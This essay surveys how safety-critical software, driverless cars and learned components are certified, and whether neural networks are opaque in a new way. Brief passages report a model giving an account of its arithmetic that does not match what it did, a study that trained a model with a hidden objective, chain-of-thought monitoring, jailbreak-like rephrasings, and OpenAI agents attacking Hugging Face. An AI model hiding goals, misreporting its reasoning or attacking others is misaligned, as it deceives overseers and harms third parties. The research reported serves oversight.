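The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for conditions that could make the system behave dangerously, such as glare or an unusual object. For known hazards, they improve the system or restrict where it drives. They also have to search for hazards they haven't thought of, for example by driving in varied places, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Uber knew jaywalkers were a hazard and trained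 its operators to expect them, but had not designed the software to account for them.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, welcomed the preliminary version because a learned system can do what its developers trained it to do without doing what they intended. They objected that the version set no strict criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data.

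UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who testified against Toyota, wrote much of it. The standard lists subjects that the safety case must cover, and a company that leaves one out has to explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't set a passing score or prescribe a design. An independent assessor must review the safety case.

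The company must also keep checking its claims once the cars are on the road. Suppose it claims in its safety case that the car recognises people pushing bicycles from 80 metres away. If the logs show that the car often doesn't recognise them until 40 metres, the claim is false and the company has to act, even if nobody has been hurt. A rule like this might have exposed the changing labels at Uber before the crash, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. But each company chooses most of its own claims, so the standard depends heavily on how demanding the assessor is.

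ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers components built with machine learning. Under it, developers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the component and its data, check that the data meet them, and monitor the component after release. An assessor could ask, for example, how many people pushing bicycles at night were in the training data. The process resembles EASA's W-shaped process for aircraft. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and it may change.

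All three standards call for better reasons to trust a system before any crash occurs. They would do little to help an investigator explain why a classifier assigned a particular label, unless the company had also chosen to keep the necessary records.

### Approval and data recording

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, carmakers need official approval under shared UN regulations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. These records can show whether the driver or the system was driving, but not what else the software detected.

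In January 2026, a UN working group agreed on a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving, and its parent body planned to vote on it that June. Under the draft, authorities would audit how a manufacturer manages safety, examine its safety case, test the vehicle, and receive reports on how the vehicle performs in service. If adopted then, the regulation could take effect in early 2027.

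Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government doesn't expect it to be fully in force until the second half of 2027. Self-driving cars will have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will be legally responsible for how each authorised car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for it. After the fatal crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. The act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information. It also allows the government to require companies to share data, and to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Later regulations will set much of the detail on what the cars must record.

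In the United States, carmakers still certify their own vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and data Tesla had used to certify the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will also consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some safety standards didn't apply. A European regulator would normally ask such questions before a car carried passengers.

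Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that many of Tesla's reports came several months or more after the crash. Federal rules on crash recorders cover data such as speed and braking, but not camera images or how the software classified objects. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's recorders saved only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and most of the useful evidence came from logs that Uber kept to develop its software. California also requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

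### Counting crashes instead

London's argument about medicine suggests another approach: asking whether driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, and worrying less about why. Waymo has the most evidence. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year.

The researchers counted the crashes that involved Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault, and estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They based the human figures on police reports, adjusting for unreported injuries and for the areas where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 99 percent) and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own later figures, quoted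 in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, are similar, with 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian accidents.

The adjustments are open to dispute, and most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the difference is too large for either problem to explain easily. A study by Waymo and Swiss Re, which used insurance liability claims instead of police reports, also found far fewer injuries. Fatal crashes are too rare for the comparison to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. It also applies only to Waymo's cars on the kinds of roads where they drove, and not to Tesla's, which use different sensors and software.

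A good average can also hide a specific fault. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating all 2,895 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. But most of the reported incidents happened after the update, so NHTSA opened another investigation in 2026. According to CNA's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency wanted to find out whether the remedy had worked.

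A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. Waymo also couldn't use the statistics to work out how to fix the fault. It isn't publicly known whether the cause was a learned component, a written rule or both. Some of the cars had stopped for the bus and then driven on, which suggests that the problem was not always a failure to detect it.

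Sometimes a company can reduce the danger without an explanation. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. The company tightened its bad-weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo can't keep its cars away from school buses as easily as it can keep them off roads that are likely to flood. The NTSB has opened its own investigation into the school bus incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), and may eventually publish an account as detailed as its report on the Tempe crash.

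## Is the opacity of learned systems different in kind?

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether a written rule or a learned component caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. If a rule was at fault, an engineer could rewrite it and check which other parts of the program depend on it. If a learned component was at fault, the company would probably have to retrain it and then retest everything it does.

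The opacity of learned systems is different in kind only if the older methods of checking software rely on something that a trained network doesn't have. The extra work alone would be a difference of degree.

### Five questions about nine systems

The table compares nine systems on five questions that a reviewer might ask. The answers are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| System | Is there an independent requirement to check against? | Can people trace each part to a purpose? | Can they repair a fault without disturbing the rest? | Does behaviour between tested inputs follow from the tests? | Could a patient expert read it? |
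|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hardly any in writing | Partly | Yes, once they find it | No | Mostly |
| A320 flight controls | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, part by part |
| Camry throttle | Partly | Partly | Unclear, as nobody confirmed a fault | No | Only in parts |
| MCAS | Yes, but the most important one was vague | Yes | Yes | Largely, because it is simple | Yes |
| ACAS Xu table | Yes, the penalties and probabilities | Yes | Not easily | Yes, it uses the nearest points | One score at a time |
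| ACAS Xu networks | Yes, the table | No | No | No, but proofs cover some regions | No |
| IDx-DR | Experts' gradings of images | Only as far as each detector | Partly | No | Only its structure |
| Uber's classifier | Labelled examples | No | No | No | No |
| End-to-end driving network | Examples of human driving | No | No | No | No |

Learned systems differ most clearly from hand-written programs in whether someone had a purpose for each part. The Therac-25's programmer left few records, and most of the Camry's variables were global, so tracing either program would have been slow and sometimes hopeless in practice. But somebody once had a reason, even if a bad one, for each instruction. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks could not have given a reason for a particular weight, even if they had kept perfect records.

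Older and learned systems differ much less in how predictably they behave between tested inputs. The Therac-25 skipped a safety check on every 256th pass, which nobody could have guessed from the previous 255. The ACAS Xu networks' outputs change more smoothly, and the networks even had trouble reproducing an abrupt penalty in the table. But reviewers of written code can also find out what happens between tests by reading the instruction and seeing that the counter will return to zero.

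Being able to read the code isn't decisive either. Two expert teams read the Camry's software and disagreed about what it could do.

Whether software has an independent requirement depends more on its task than on how people made it. The ACAS Xu networks have a table of correct advice to match, which is far more complete than anything AECL wrote down for the Therac-25, while the makers of a pedestrian detector have nothing comparable.

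### The case for a difference of degree

Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. An intensional understanding covers what its makers wanted it to do, how they went about it, and why they chose that design over others. An extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Neither requires knowing the reason for each weight, so Kroll holds that no system is wholly inscrutable. A system's makers must at some point have judged it fit for a use, and a regulator can ask them why. He would call it malpractice to use technology that was inadequate for the purpose.

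Measurement alone can reveal a lot. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a program that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared the ratings with what happened later and found, without needing to see inside the program, that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

But this method needs plenty of outcomes to measure. Flight controls must fail so rarely that nobody can measure the rate, so a regulator has to rely on intensional understanding. For conventional software, that understanding can extend from the purpose of the whole program down to individual lines, but for a network it covers only the choice of data, the network's design and the training method. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, but thinks that people who worry about this are looking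 at the wrong level. For flight controls, however, much of the evidence has come from the mechanistic level.

Kroll also imagines a loan-approval model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their debts. He says careful validation should lead the lender to reject it, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. The example helps his case less than it seems to, because such a mistake can improve a model's score in validation on past records. This would have happened with the pneumonia model that drew the wrong lesson from asthma patients. Researchers found that mistake by reading the model's rules.

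Kroll also argues that opacity comes from power, because the people who control a system decide what everyone else can see. The earlier cases support this. AECL refused to release the Therac-25's code, Boeing didn't tell most pilots that MCAS existed, and Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

In a related argument, Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, says the debate about algorithms concentrates too much on opacity and too little on who has to answer to whom. She describes accountability as a social practice in which people explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. One of her examples is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where customers, regulators and the company agreed that the company owed an explanation. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and applied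 full pollution controls only during those tests. The people who wrote the software knew exactly what it did, but regulators did not.

Power explains less about the crash in Tempe. Uber gave investigators its logs, but nobody has published a reason for the changing labels. The company's judgement that its car was fit to test with a supervisor explains why the car was on the road, but not why the classifier labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Kroll prefers policies that bring out a system's assumptions to explanations of everything it does. Such policies would meet much of the design demand but little of the incident demand. His views on reproducibility are more useful to an investigator. He points out that developers can build any computer system so that it can repeat what it did, and considers it malpractice not to when they should.

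Learned systems arguably also narrow the long-standing gap in understanding between companies and outsiders. The engineers who wrote a large conventional program understand it far better than an auditor who sees it for the first time. Neither the engineers nor the auditor can learn much from reading a network's weights. The company's engineers do know how they collected and labelled the data, which type of network they chose and how they set up the training. Much of the code for this comes from standard libraries, and the rest is fairly short. An auditor with full access might therefore match the company's understanding sooner than NASA could match Toyota's.

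This is a good reason to give auditors access to the data, although a large company may have more data than anyone could review. The same point is less reassuring about opacity, since the gap between insiders and outsiders narrows mainly because insiders know less. Before the 737 MAX crashes, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. A network could have a similar weakness without anyone at the company knowing enough to ask about it.

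### Are people any more transparent?

Another defence of learned systems is that people are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge or a bank manager can give reasons, but these don't describe what happened in the brain, and people often invent them afterwards without realising it. Since society accepts such reasons anyway, the paper argues that explanations from a machine should aim for the same practical level, rather than a detailed account of its inner workings.

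Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent because it is already at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

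The comparison with people fits some cases better than others. IDx-DR does work that eye specialists do, and they would struggle to say exactly how they recognise a damaged retina. But ACAS X would replace TCAS, whose rules people wrote. A network in an aircraft would often replace conventional software, which its makers had to account for in detail. Asking the same of the network holds both to the same standard, even if the network can't meet it.

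Even where software does replace a person, regulators have reasons to ask more of it than of the person. A strange blind spot in a network is shared by every car that runs it, whereas a driver's blind spot endangers only the people near one car. Investigators can also question a driver and compare the answers with other evidence. In Tempe they established that the operator had been looking down at her phone, which is enough explanation for most purposes because everyone knows how distraction affects people.

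### The case for a difference in kind

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for judging whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. More study can remove epistemic opacity unless it is essential.

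Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, though his description also sounds like neural networks. He traced the change to the 1940s, when scientists first ran simulations on electronic computers. The calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can follow them all. So if essential opacity is a difference in kind, it separates hand calculation from computing, and conventional software can be on the same side as neural networks. Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim, in *Living with Opaque Technologies*, think some opacity is inherent in AI and, because simulations are similarly opaque, propose studying how society has dealt with them.

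Humphreys distinguishes essential opacity from the ordinary division of labour, in which no single person understands everything but the group does. People understand the A320's software this way. Each reviewer knows some of the parts, and the documents connect them. A team cannot divide up an ACAS Xu network like this, because a thousand people with 13 weights each would understand no more of it than one person would. The Camry's software is in between, since people could divide up its functions but not the millions of ways its tasks could fail together.

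The answer also depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to mention. Kroll could say that individual weights are irrelevant if the developers have good evidence that the whole network works. That may satisfy a regulator, but an investigator who wants to know why a classifier changed its output needs to know more about what happened inside it.

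Boge, another philosopher, argues that AI systems seem to have a new dimension of opacity. In a complex simulation, it may be unclear how the program gets from its equations to a result, but scientists chose the equations and know what they stand for. With a network, it may be unclear both how it reaches a result and what it has learned from the data. For example, a network trained to find pneumonia in X-rays may have partly learned to recognise which hospital took them. In an earlier paper, Boge and Grünke asked whether any kind of opacity is unique to machine learning or simulation, or whether both continue something older in science.

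### Three kinds of transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, helps to locate the difference. She leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise and divides what skilled people can know about a system into three types:

- Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, or the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out that algorithm.
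- Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data and on a particular machine.

A system can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others, and conventional software can lack all of them. Climate models lose functional transparency as scientists join smaller models together and add kludges, local fixes with no theoretical justification. The kludges are much like the patches Minsky described in 1967.

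Creel's example of poor structural transparency comes from cosmology, where scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. Her example for run transparency is telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data. Nobody could find such an error by reading the program, just as nobody could confirm Airbus's explanation for the JetBlue incident from the code alone.

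Neural networks are surprisingly transparent in some respects. An engineer can trace a small network neuron by neuron and, with the right records, repeat a run exactly. That is more than investigators could do with the Therac-25, which kept no log. But Creel concludes that neural networks lack functional transparency, because people know the algorithm that trained the network but not the "algorithm" that the network learned.

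Her climate models also lack functional transparency, so that lack doesn't separate networks from all older software. But their histories differ. Programmers normally start with an algorithm and write code to carry it out, though patches may later obscure it. With a deep network, nobody ever had the learned algorithm in mind, so a reviewer has no original design to recover.

This affects repairs too. Google's researchers once made a network produce pictures of what it associated with the word "dumbbell", and many of the pictures included part of an arm. The network's training pictures probably showed few dumbbells without someone lifting them. Creel says it would be hard to work out which neurons to change, so researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining the network, for example with more pictures of dumbbells on their own. Retraining may well work, but it can also change how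 the network responds to other objects.

### Missing requirements and strange inputs

Developers of a pedestrian detector have to use labelled pictures in place of a detailed requirement. This is a serious obstacle to certification, but it comes from the task, since a programmer writing the detector by hand would have the same problem. Missing requirements also predate machine learning, as the Therac-25 and the A320 accident in Warsaw show.

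However, engineers mostly didn't use conventional software for such tasks because they couldn't write the rules. Learning makes these products possible, so regulators now face a kind of task they rarely had to certify before. Learned systems also differ in how they can be corrected after an accident. Once investigators understood the Warsaw crash, engineers could write a better rule for the spoilers and check the program against it. After the Tempe crash, Uber could do the same for the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. For the classifier, it could only write something like "recognise people pushing bicycles", and it would need another collection of pictures to check that.

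Adversarial examples are a more unusual problem. These are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 58 percent confidence and changed each pixel by a tiny amount. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

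Language models have a similar weakness. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. The paper concludes that a good score on a fixed set of tests could lead a regulator to approve an unsafe system.

Conventional software can also fail on unexpected inputs. Certain keystrokes entered within eight seconds could make a Therac-25 deliver a massive overdose, and hackers exploit inputs that programmers didn't expect. But such failures usually come from a mistake that someone can find and correct, after which the input is harmless. A network's error on the panda picture can't be traced to a faulty weight. Developers can train a network on altered pictures to make it more resistant to similar ones, but an attacker can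 often find others that cause errors. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that no small change to a chosen input will cause an error, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks, but this is much harder for large networks.

Levy and Perl propose using statistics instead of proof. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability, and a tool called RoMA would estimate whether the network meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be made to follow one with a standard conversion, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a set limit. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes, and its estimates came within 1 percent of exact calculations that took hours.

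RoMA doesn't need access to the weights, which makes it practical for commercial systems. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, and the tool doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because it picks changes at random rather than searching for the worst one as an attacker would. An estimate of one failure in a billion would also depend on the far end of the curve, where there would be hardly any samples. Butler and Finelli had a similar objection to predicting very rare bugs from common ones.

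The difference in kind is therefore real but fairly narrow. Older software was already too large for one person to understand, too complicated to test fully and often secret. But the smallest parts of a learned component, unlike those of older software, never had a purpose that a reviewer could check them against. This weakens traceability at the point where DO-178 depends on it most. It matters less where a trial can measure the result, as with IDx-DR, or where engineers can put an interlock or a simple written rule between the network and the danger.

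### What researchers can recover from inside a network

This conclusion could change if researchers learned to work out what the parts of a trained network do, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. Reviewers often have to work out the same thing about old code whose author has left.

Single neurons are usually hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler model to break the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to match something a person would recognise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this approach to trace how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed short pieces of text.

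In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Because the answer changed as expected, this is good evidence that the features did what the researchers thought.

In another test, the model added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Like the program that identified birds, it gave a plausible explanation that didn't match what it had done.

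The Anthropic researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that even a short text could take hours of work. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make analysis easier by training small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, they found a small group of connections that performed the task. The model could still do the task when they disabled everything else, but failed when they removed that group. This comes close to tracing a part to a purpose, but such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability.

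DO-178 also requires reviewers to look for code that nobody asked for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested a similar kind of search by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only use the model from outside. This supports Kroll's view that access matters, and suggests that looking at behaviour alone isn't always enough to find a hidden goal.

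These methods are improving quickly, so their limits in 2025 may not last. But a reviewer of level A code can ask about any part and expect an answer. To offer the same for a network, researchers would have to go from finding some features to explaining nearly everything the network computes, including behaviour that nobody thought to look for. If they ever managed this, networks would differ from old, badly documented code mostly in degree.

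### Models without a fixed purpose

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, make the problem of requirements worse because they have no fixed intended function. The same model may translate a letter, write software and answer a question about medicine, so its makers can't list everything it should do. A company that uses the model for one task can still write requirements for that task, and Kroll would say it must justify its choice, but the company may know little about how the model works. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text can serve as a kind of log, although the example of the sum shows that a model's account of itself may be false. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of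 Thought Monitorability* that changes in how developers train models could make this text less useful for monitoring. An investigator could then have less evidence about how a newer model reached its answer than about an older one, even if the newer model made fewer mistakes.

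## How the standards came about and whether they worked

The new standards for learned components borrow a lot from the older software standards, so it matters whether the older ones made anyone safer. The software standards only partly fit the common aviation saying that rules are written in blood, meaning that each one exists because somebody died.

### Did accidents produce the standards?

| Date | Accidents and recalls | Standards, laws and guidance |
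|---|---|---|
| 1982–1985 | | DO-178, then DO-178A |
| 1985–1987 | Therac-25 overdoses | |
| 1988 | Fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform | |
| 1992 | | DO-178B; British safety case rules for offshore platforms |
| 1993 | A320 accident in Warsaw | |
| 1996 | | FDA rule on design controls |
| 2006 | Nimrod fire over Afghanistan | IEC 62304; work begins on ISO 26262 |
| 2009–2010 | Toyota's large recalls | FDA draft guidance on infusion pumps |
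| 2011 | | ISO 26262; DO-178C |
| 2018–2019 | Uber crash in Tempe; two 737 MAX crashes | Preliminary version of ISO 21448 |
| 2020 | | US aircraft certification act; UL 4600 |
| 2024 | | ISO/PAS 8800 for learned components in cars |
| 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack the company Hugging Face | OpenAI's proposal for training runs |

The saying fits laws best. Congress passed the aircraft certification act less than two years after the second 737 MAX crash. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

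Technical standards have mostly been prompted by new technology rather than by accidents or recalls. DO-178 came out as computers were entering aircraft, and work on ISO 26262 began before Toyota's large recalls. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 appeared less than a year after the Tempe crash, too soon for the crash to be the main reason for it. IEC 62304 came so long after the Therac-25 recall that the recall was probably not the main reason for it either.

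The FDA's rules are somewhere in between. The agency justified design controls by citing years of recalls, of which the Therac-25's was only one, and it issued guidance on infusion pumps in response to thousands of reports of smaller failures.

Accidents can still shape a standard that would have existed anyway, because its writers read the investigators' reports. Rushby thinks this is one reason aviation's standards are good. But anyone who starts with a famous accident and looks for the rule that followed will overestimate the connection. For example, DO-178B stayed in force for another 18 years after the Warsaw accident.

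### What regulators accepted instead of understanding

Regulators allowed these systems into use, or back into use, without anyone fully understanding the software. They relied on five other things, some of which work better than others for learned components:

- **Records of process**, such as the documents that link an airliner's code to its requirements. Developers can keep similar records of data and training, but not of what each weight is for.
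- **Independent barriers**, such as the circuits that could stop the Therac-25's beam. These carry over well because they don't depend on how anyone made the software.
- **Limits on use**, such as the FDA's decision to authorise IDx-DR with one camera. These also carry over to a component with a single task, but they are hard to define for a general-purpose model.
- **Operating experience**, as when regulators sent the A320 fleet back to the version of its software before L104. A learned component can build up a record too, but retraining can make that record a poor guide.
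- **Accident investigation**, as when NHTSA asked NASA to examine Camrys that were already on the road. Good logs can show what a learned component did, but investigators may not find a cause that engineers can correct directly.

Barriers also need a safe state to fall back on. A radiation machine can turn its beam off, but a driverless car in fast traffic has no equally simple option, since stopping suddenly can cause a crash.

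### MacKenzie's count of the dead

In 1994, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie published an attempt to count everyone in the world who had died in a computer-related accident up to the end of 1992. He reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

MacKenzie's main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann and his readers collected reports of computer failures, mostly from the press. MacKenzie went through every issue for fatal cases, then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each one. He counted a death if the computer was an important part of the cause, even if nothing in it had broken.

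| Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Problems between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of radiotherapy patients |
| Physical causes, nearly all of them radio or other electromagnetic interference | 48 |
| Software errors | 30 |
| Too little information to say | 9 |

Software errors therefore caused less than 3 percent of the deaths. Two of the 30 people they killed died from Therac-25 overdoses, and the other 28 were American soldiers killed by an Iraqi missile in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. A Patriot air defence system should have tried to intercept the missile. Its clock counted tenths of a second, which the software converted to seconds with a small error because a computer cannot store one tenth exactly in binary. An upgrade had made the conversion more accurate, but its programmers had left out the new routine in one place, so two parts of the program calculated slightly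 different times. The difference grew as the system ran, and after more than 100 hours it had reached about a third of a second, enough for the radar to lose track of the missile. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

The largest category includes programs that worked as their developers intended but whose users misunderstood what was happening. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, staff adjusted radiation doses by hand for the distance to the patient's skin, as they always had. They didn't realise that the software they had used since 1982 already made the same adjustment. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before anyone noticed in 1991. Many would have died of cancer anyway, so the number of deaths caused by the error is estimated only as "tens".

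In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it as climbing. The large display did not show changes in altitude as they happened. In 1992, an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87. The investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The control unit showed either setting as a two-digit number.

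All these people needed an answer to the operation demand, and a standard for correct code would not have given them one.

MacKenzie warned that his total was uncertain and wrote it as 1,100 ± 1,000, because a stricter definition would remove many cases and a fuller search might double their number. Three air disasters account for about three-quarters of the total. His sources were mostly in English and missed many deaths in factories. Software errors leave no physical trace, so some may have been counted under other causes.

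Even an exact count would not have shown whether the standards worked. Software errors might have killed few people because developers were careful, or because computers controlled few dangerous things in 1992. MacKenzie could not calculate a risk because he had no figures for how much people used the machines. He asked public agencies to collect data on such accidents across all industries.

Medicine still had a similar problem in 2018. According to a lecture published by Gresham College (2018), the official British figure for events that seriously harm or kill patients was 10,800 a year. The lecturers estimated that the true number was higher and called for urgent independent research. Most of these events may not have involved computers, but without a reliable count of serious accidents, a health service will struggle to tell how many involve software.

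### Do the methods make software safer?

A committee of the US National Research Council looked for evidence that particular methods of developing or certifying software worked, and found very little. In its 2007 report, *Software for Dependable Systems*, the committee said that incomplete and unreliable data on software failures made it hard to judge these methods. It wanted developers to state explicitly what they claimed about a system and support those claims with evidence, not just follow a recommended process.

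Ladkin (2005) had been blunter in *Taking Software Seriously*, writing that "no reliable correlation has ever been demonstrated" between following a model of the development process and the quality of the software. He thought more highly of mathematical methods, partly because some of their users had measured the results. Good practice at the time left just under one defect per thousand lines of code. One of those users, the British company Praxis, had reported 0.22 per thousand on a system that advises helicopter pilots landing on ships, and 0.04 on a smart card project. The figures are impressive, but they come from one company and measure defects rather than accidents.

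In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but doubts that formal assessment could have made them so, because no test or calculation can establish such low failure rates in advance. He gives more credit to cautious design. Manufacturers base each new airliner closely on earlier ones, and decades of service reveal problems that nobody predicted. Investigators explain the failures, and engineers correct them. This process is slow, and some problems are found through fatal accidents. Downer argues that it can't work for nuclear reactors, which have far less operating experience.

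IBM figures that Ladkin cites show why long service is so useful for finding design errors. A third of the errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years on a single machine. IBM could hardly have found them by testing, but customers found them because they ran a great many machines.

Downer's argument is weaker for software than for wings or engines. An engineer who makes a wing slightly thicker can usually expect it to behave much like the old one. In software, as MacKenzie points out, changing a single bit can have devastating effects. The 737 had been in service for about 50 years when Boeing added MCAS to it. Downer could reply that the trouble came from MCAS because it was new, but then manufacturers need a way to judge whether a change is small, and they can't judge that by how much of the code changed.

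### The standard or the culture?

Rushby defends standards because they preserve experience. Committee members who have seen many projects know about mistakes that a single company might never have met, so the standards they write set a minimum that a careless developer can't easily go below. US law requires the committees that write aviation's guidelines to meet in public, so outsiders can object. Coding errors, the main target of DO-178, have caused very little trouble in airliners, which is consistent with the view that the standard works.

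But Rushby also says that nobody knows exactly how well DO-178 works, or why. The companies that follow it have other advantages, such as long experience, and there are no airliners built by equally careful companies without the standard to compare with theirs. We therefore can't tell from the accident record how much DO-178 itself contributes to safety.

The 737 MAX crashes provide little evidence about whether DO-178 prevents coding errors when managers put pressure on engineers, as they did at Boeing. The software standard stayed in place, but the dangerous mistakes were in the requirements for MCAS.

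The standard and the culture may not be separate. Years of tracing every line of code to a requirement could teach engineers to be careful in other ways. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby is uneasy about depending on this carefulness, because a regulator can check whether a company has met a written requirement but can't easily check its habits. A company new to aviation could produce all the right documents without having those habits.

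Better data would help. Daniels was inspired by research in the late 1980s in which carmakers gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology detailed figures from their factories. The researchers could measure how much difference particular working practices made. He doubts that aviation companies have similar figures on software defects, or that they would share them.

### Safety cases as an alternative

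The people who write a standard have to agree on what evidence is enough. Rushby compares this to making a safety case for a whole class of products, except that they publish the list of evidence but not the argument. With an individual safety case, a company has to write out the argument for its own system, and a reviewer can challenge it.

The method developed mainly in Britain. The nuclear industry began using early forms of it after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and the inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended it for offshore platforms. Until then, an operator could comply with a long list of detailed rules without considering how a fire in one part of a platform might spread to the rest. Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to identify the major hazards themselves and show that they had controlled them.

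In the United States, the FDA tried safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or food into a patient's body at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps, some involving deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. One software fault, called key bounce, made a pump register one key press more than once, so a nurse who typed 10 might get 100.

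The FDA recommended in draft guidance in 2010, and again in the final version in 2014, that pump manufacturers submit a safety case. A manufacturer might claim that its pump always delivers the dose the nurse intended. It would then divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the pump registers each key press once and that the nurse can see the dose before starting, and give test results for each. Key bounce would be hard to overlook in such an argument, as long as the manufacturer thought to include the keypad. It is hard to tell how much safety cases helped, because the FDA also asked for more testing with users at about the same time.

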